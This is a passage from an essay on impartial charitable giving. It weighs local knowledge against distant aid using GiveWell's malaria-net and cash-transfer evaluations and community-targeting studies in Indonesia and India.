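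A recent grant shows more clearly how uncertain these numbers are. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation — ITN Campaigns in DRC in 2027-2029 (May 2026)* (2026) describes a $276 million grant for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which GiveWell expects to prevent about 67,000 deaths, or one for every $4,100. Its best guess is that the grant is 16 times as cost-effective as its benchmark for comparing programmes, but the 25th and 75th percentiles of its estimate are 5.4 and 20.8 times. At 5.4 times, the grant would do about a third as much good as GiveWell expects and would fall just below the 6 times it requires. These estimates leave out effects on the distant future, about which an agent may need imprecise credences whether it helps people at home or abroad.

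The same grant also helps explain why donors don't need to know the recipients. GiveWell estimates that 8.4% of children in the country die before they are five, and that malaria contributes to more than half of those deaths. Without mass campaigns, only about a quarter of children would sleep under a net. Because so many children need the same thing, finding out about each of them would add very little.

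However, the donors rely on a lot of knowledge that others have gathered. Researchers have tested nets in many studies, and GiveWell says its analysis of recent data from the country found that past campaigns reduced child deaths about as much as it had predicted. So the premise that help works best where *the agent* knows most looks false, at least for donations. A more plausible premise is that help works badly where *nobody* knows much.

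An agent often has to choose between things that money can't replace, such as an hour of company for a lonely friend. But it can work for that hour instead and send the pay to the Congo. At $30 an hour and $5,500 per life, with 40 healthy years for each child saved, an hour's pay buys about 80 days of healthy life, and few visits do that much good. This argument is weaker for time that the agent can't sell, such as the evening after a full day's work, so an impartial agent might reasonably spend its money far away and most of that time close to home.

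### Letting the recipients choose

The charity GiveDirectly sends about $1,000 by mobile phone to households in poor parts of five African countries, and they can spend it as they like. It used to select households with thatched roofs, but it now usually pays everyone in a village if it expects more than 80% of the residents to be extremely poor. It therefore needs to know where poor villages are, but very little about each household.

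GiveWell's *GiveDirectly’s Cash for Poverty Relief Program* (2024) estimates that people in the Rwandan households each consume about $533 worth of goods a year, after adjusting for prices, and that the transfer raises this by 76% in the first year. Someone who consumes $40,000 a year has 75 times as much, so with logarithmic utility a small amount of extra money is worth 75 times as much to the Rwandan. In its model, GiveWell counts doubling one person's consumption for a year as one unit of value, and assumes that the same amount of extra consumption does more good for poorer people.

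The transfers also seem to help people who don't receive them, because recipients spend some of the money in nearby villages. Taken at face value, one Kenyan trial suggests that these gains to others are about 180% of the recipients' own gains in consumption. GiveWell found this surprisingly large and counted only 60 to 70%. Another study of the Kenyan programme found 45% fewer deaths among children under five, and GiveWell halved that effect. After all its adjustments, GiveWell thinks cash is 3 to 4 times as cost-effective as it used to believe. For Rwanda, its best guess is 3.3 times, with a middle range of 2.0 to 4.1.

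Even so, GiveWell rates cash at only 30 to 40% of the cost-effectiveness of the last programmes it can afford to fund. The earlier example, in which recipients chose better than the agent between meals and lifts, assumed that money would buy either form of help equally well. GiveWell's reason for the lower rating is that cash is an expensive way to save lives, because it costs a lot per household and doesn't go specifically to those at greatest medical risk. Researchers' knowledge about malaria in a population can be more useful than what each family knows about itself.

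The ranking also depends on how much a year of higher consumption is worth compared with saving a life. GiveWell bases its answer on surveys of donors, its own staff and people in Kenya and Ghana, and admits that reasonable people could disagree. Someone who valued consumption about three times as highly would rate cash roughly as highly as GiveWell's other options. But this disagreement is about which distant people to help and how, so it gives a donor in a rich country no reason to favour people nearby.

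### How much do neighbours know?

When need varies a lot *within* a village, somebody has to work out who should get help. Neighbours ought to be good at this if local knowledge is as valuable as the argument for local focus assumes.

Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2012), in *Targeting the Poor*, tested this in 640 neighbourhoods in Indonesia, which averaged 54 households each. The government was giving poor households a single payment of about $3. In a random third of the neighbourhoods, officials recorded 49 facts about each household, such as its type of roof and whether it owned a motorbike, and used a formula to predict how much it consumed. In another third, residents met and ranked all the households from richest to poorest by placing name cards along a string. In the rest, officials applied the formula only to the households that residents had ranked poorest.

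The formula was a fairly crude substitute for knowing people. It accounted for 48% of the variance in consumption, and it could miss a family in a large house that had just become poor because someone was too ill to work. Yet the residents' error rate in identifying households that lived on less than about $2 a day per person was 3 percentage points (about 10%) higher than the formula's. The residents did at least as well as the formula at finding the very poorest.

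The residents' rankings contained information about consumption that the formula missed, and the residents also seem to have had a different idea of poverty, which gave more weight to a household's ability to earn. For example, they considered widows poorer than other people with the same consumption. Their rankings matched people's own assessments of how poor they were more closely than the formula did, and led to 60% fewer complaints. An impartial agent that cares about welfare, and treats consumption only as evidence of it, might therefore prefer the residents' list.

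Alatas and colleagues also found direct evidence that thinking takes effort. The meetings averaged about 1.7 hours, and the organisers presented the households in random order. Residents ranked the first households more accurately than the formula did, but their accuracy fell as the meeting went on.

Running the meetings cost $65 per neighbourhood, compared with $146 for the formula and $166 for the combination. Including the residents' time, the costs were $110, $153 and $213. About 16 households received $3 each, so every method cost more than the households received. A programme that paid each household $10 a month for a year would give away nearly $2,000 per neighbourhood, which would make the expense much easier to justify.

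In a trial on the edge of the city of Amravati, India, Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2022), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, asked 1,345 small business owners which of their neighbours would make the best use of a grant. This is harder to judge than who is poor. The researchers put the owners into groups of about five who lived close together, had them rank one another, and then gave $100 to a randomly chosen third.

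The average owner earned a return of 9.4% a month on the grant, while owners whose neighbours ranked them in the top third earned between 24% and 30%. VoxDev's *Allocating capital to microentrepreneurs through community surveys in India* reports that using the rankings to hand out the grants would have more than tripled business growth. The rankings remained useful after the researchers accounted for many facts about the owners that an outsider could record. Masetto and Ubfal, in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, later reproduced the main findings and found one minor coding error.

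So neighbours can know things that outsiders would struggle to find out. But someone else can pay for the help, and an agent on another continent could use the neighbours' rankings.

### Local knowledge without local loyalty

But people who know their neighbours well also tend to like some of them more than others. Hussam and colleagues told half the owners that the rankings were only for research, and the other half that they would help decide who got the grants. In the second group, the correlation between rankings and results was 30 to 34% lower, because owners favoured themselves, their families and their close friends.

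The share of variance explained is the square of the correlation, so this loss cuts the share by about half. If the same thing happened to the intermediary who visits our stranger, the share would fall from 0.64 to about 0.3, and the intermediary's report would add about 1 instead of 2 to the value of the agent's help.

The researchers partly remedied this by paying some owners for truthful reports, using a formula that scored each person's answers against what the others said. The payments made people's reports about each other much more accurate and reduced favouritism towards family and friends, but did little to improve what people said about themselves. In our example, the agent should be willing to give up as much as 1 to get honest reports. The informant can still love her family more than strangers, as long as the payment is enough to stop this from affecting her report.

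In Indonesia, Alatas and colleagues found no sign that local leaders steered money to their relatives. In half of the neighbourhoods that held meetings, only leaders attended, and the error rate was the same as in the other half. Leaders and their relatives were less likely to get on the list than under the formula. The Indian result doesn't contradict this, because the owners there favoured their own friends and family, not local leaders. The $3 payment in Indonesia was also less tempting than the $100 grant in India. Perhaps speaking in public kept the Indonesians honest, but in India public reporting made no difference when grants were at stake.

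### The price of relying on others

A donor to the Congolese nets depends on GiveWell to choose the grant, the Against Malaria Foundation to buy the nets, and the national malaria programme and its partners to help plan and deliver them. These organisations can use local knowledge that no donor has. For example, $54 million of the grant is for extra campaigns in five badly affected provinces, and GiveWell will release it only if the malaria programme and its partners agree that the campaigns are feasible.

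A donor can't assume that everyone in the chain will do what they promised. About $9 million of the grant will pay for surveys to check that nets reach households and that people use them. GiveWell expects 8% of the nets to be lost before delivery. If we treat the rest of the grant as money for nets, the surveys are worth their cost if losses would exceed 11% without them.

Donors can also trust charities too much. The foundation has worked with the Congolese malaria programme for more than ten years, but mostly by buying nets that other organisations delivered. It has never managed a campaign's delivery by itself, as it will in several provinces under this grant. GiveWell acknowledges that this could lead to delays or worse campaigns. The foundation's past success at buying nets is some, but not very strong, evidence that it will deliver them well. GiveWell (2017) also warns that charities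 often publish misleadingly optimistic figures about their own cost-effectiveness, so a donor who trusts whichever charity claims the most may do less good than one who gives close to home.

An adviser with enough followers can also affect what other donors do. The grant will provide about two-thirds of the money for nets in the country, and GiveWell worries that other funders may give less as a result. Its estimate already allows for some of these changes. The grant will buy up to 92 million nets, but GiveWell thinks it will get only about 46 million more nets to people, mainly because another funder will now put money into delivery that it would have spent partly on nets. If the agent took credit for all 92 million, it would make the same mistake as Jones, who counted his share of a group's success instead of the difference he made.

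### When everyone has the same adviser

GiveWell's *Re-evaluating the Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers* (2024) announced the much higher estimate for GiveDirectly's programme. GiveDirectly (2024) says that thousands of its donors first decided to give after reading GiveWell's evaluation. It also quotes GiveWell as saying that GiveWell hadn't formally reviewed the evidence since 2019. If the new estimate is right, everyone who relied on the old one was wrong by a factor of three or four. GiveWell says the correction didn't change its list of top charities, because it still thinks the programmes it funds are at least twice as good as GiveDirectly's. But a donor choosing between cash transfers and a hospital at home might have decided differently with the new estimate.

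Such mistakes matter more as an adviser's influence grows. GiveWell projects that it may direct $1 billion or more in 2026, and Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, has renewed its support for GiveWell's recommendations.

Donors can still have good reason to share an adviser. Suppose 1,000 donors each make one gift a year, which will do 30 units of good if they choose the better of two charities and 20 if they choose the other. On their own, they choose correctly 60% of the time, so each gift does 26 units on average. If they all follow one adviser who is right 90% of the time, the average rises to 29. Each year, there is then a 10% chance that every gift goes to the worse charity, but an agent that maximises expected value should accept that risk because the expected good is 3 units higher per gift.

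When all the donors follow the same adviser, a mistake is harder to notice because none of them gives to the other charity and finds out that it was better. If the adviser is wrong, the donors together lose 10,000 units a year. An independent review that found the mistake after one year instead of five would save 40,000 units. With a 10% chance of a mistake, the review would save 4,000 units on average, so it would be worth doing even if it cost 2,000.

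A donor who cared only about what their own gifts achieved would value this review at 4 units and wouldn't pay for it. An impartial donor also counts the good that everyone else's gifts would do, and so should pay for the review if nobody else is going to.
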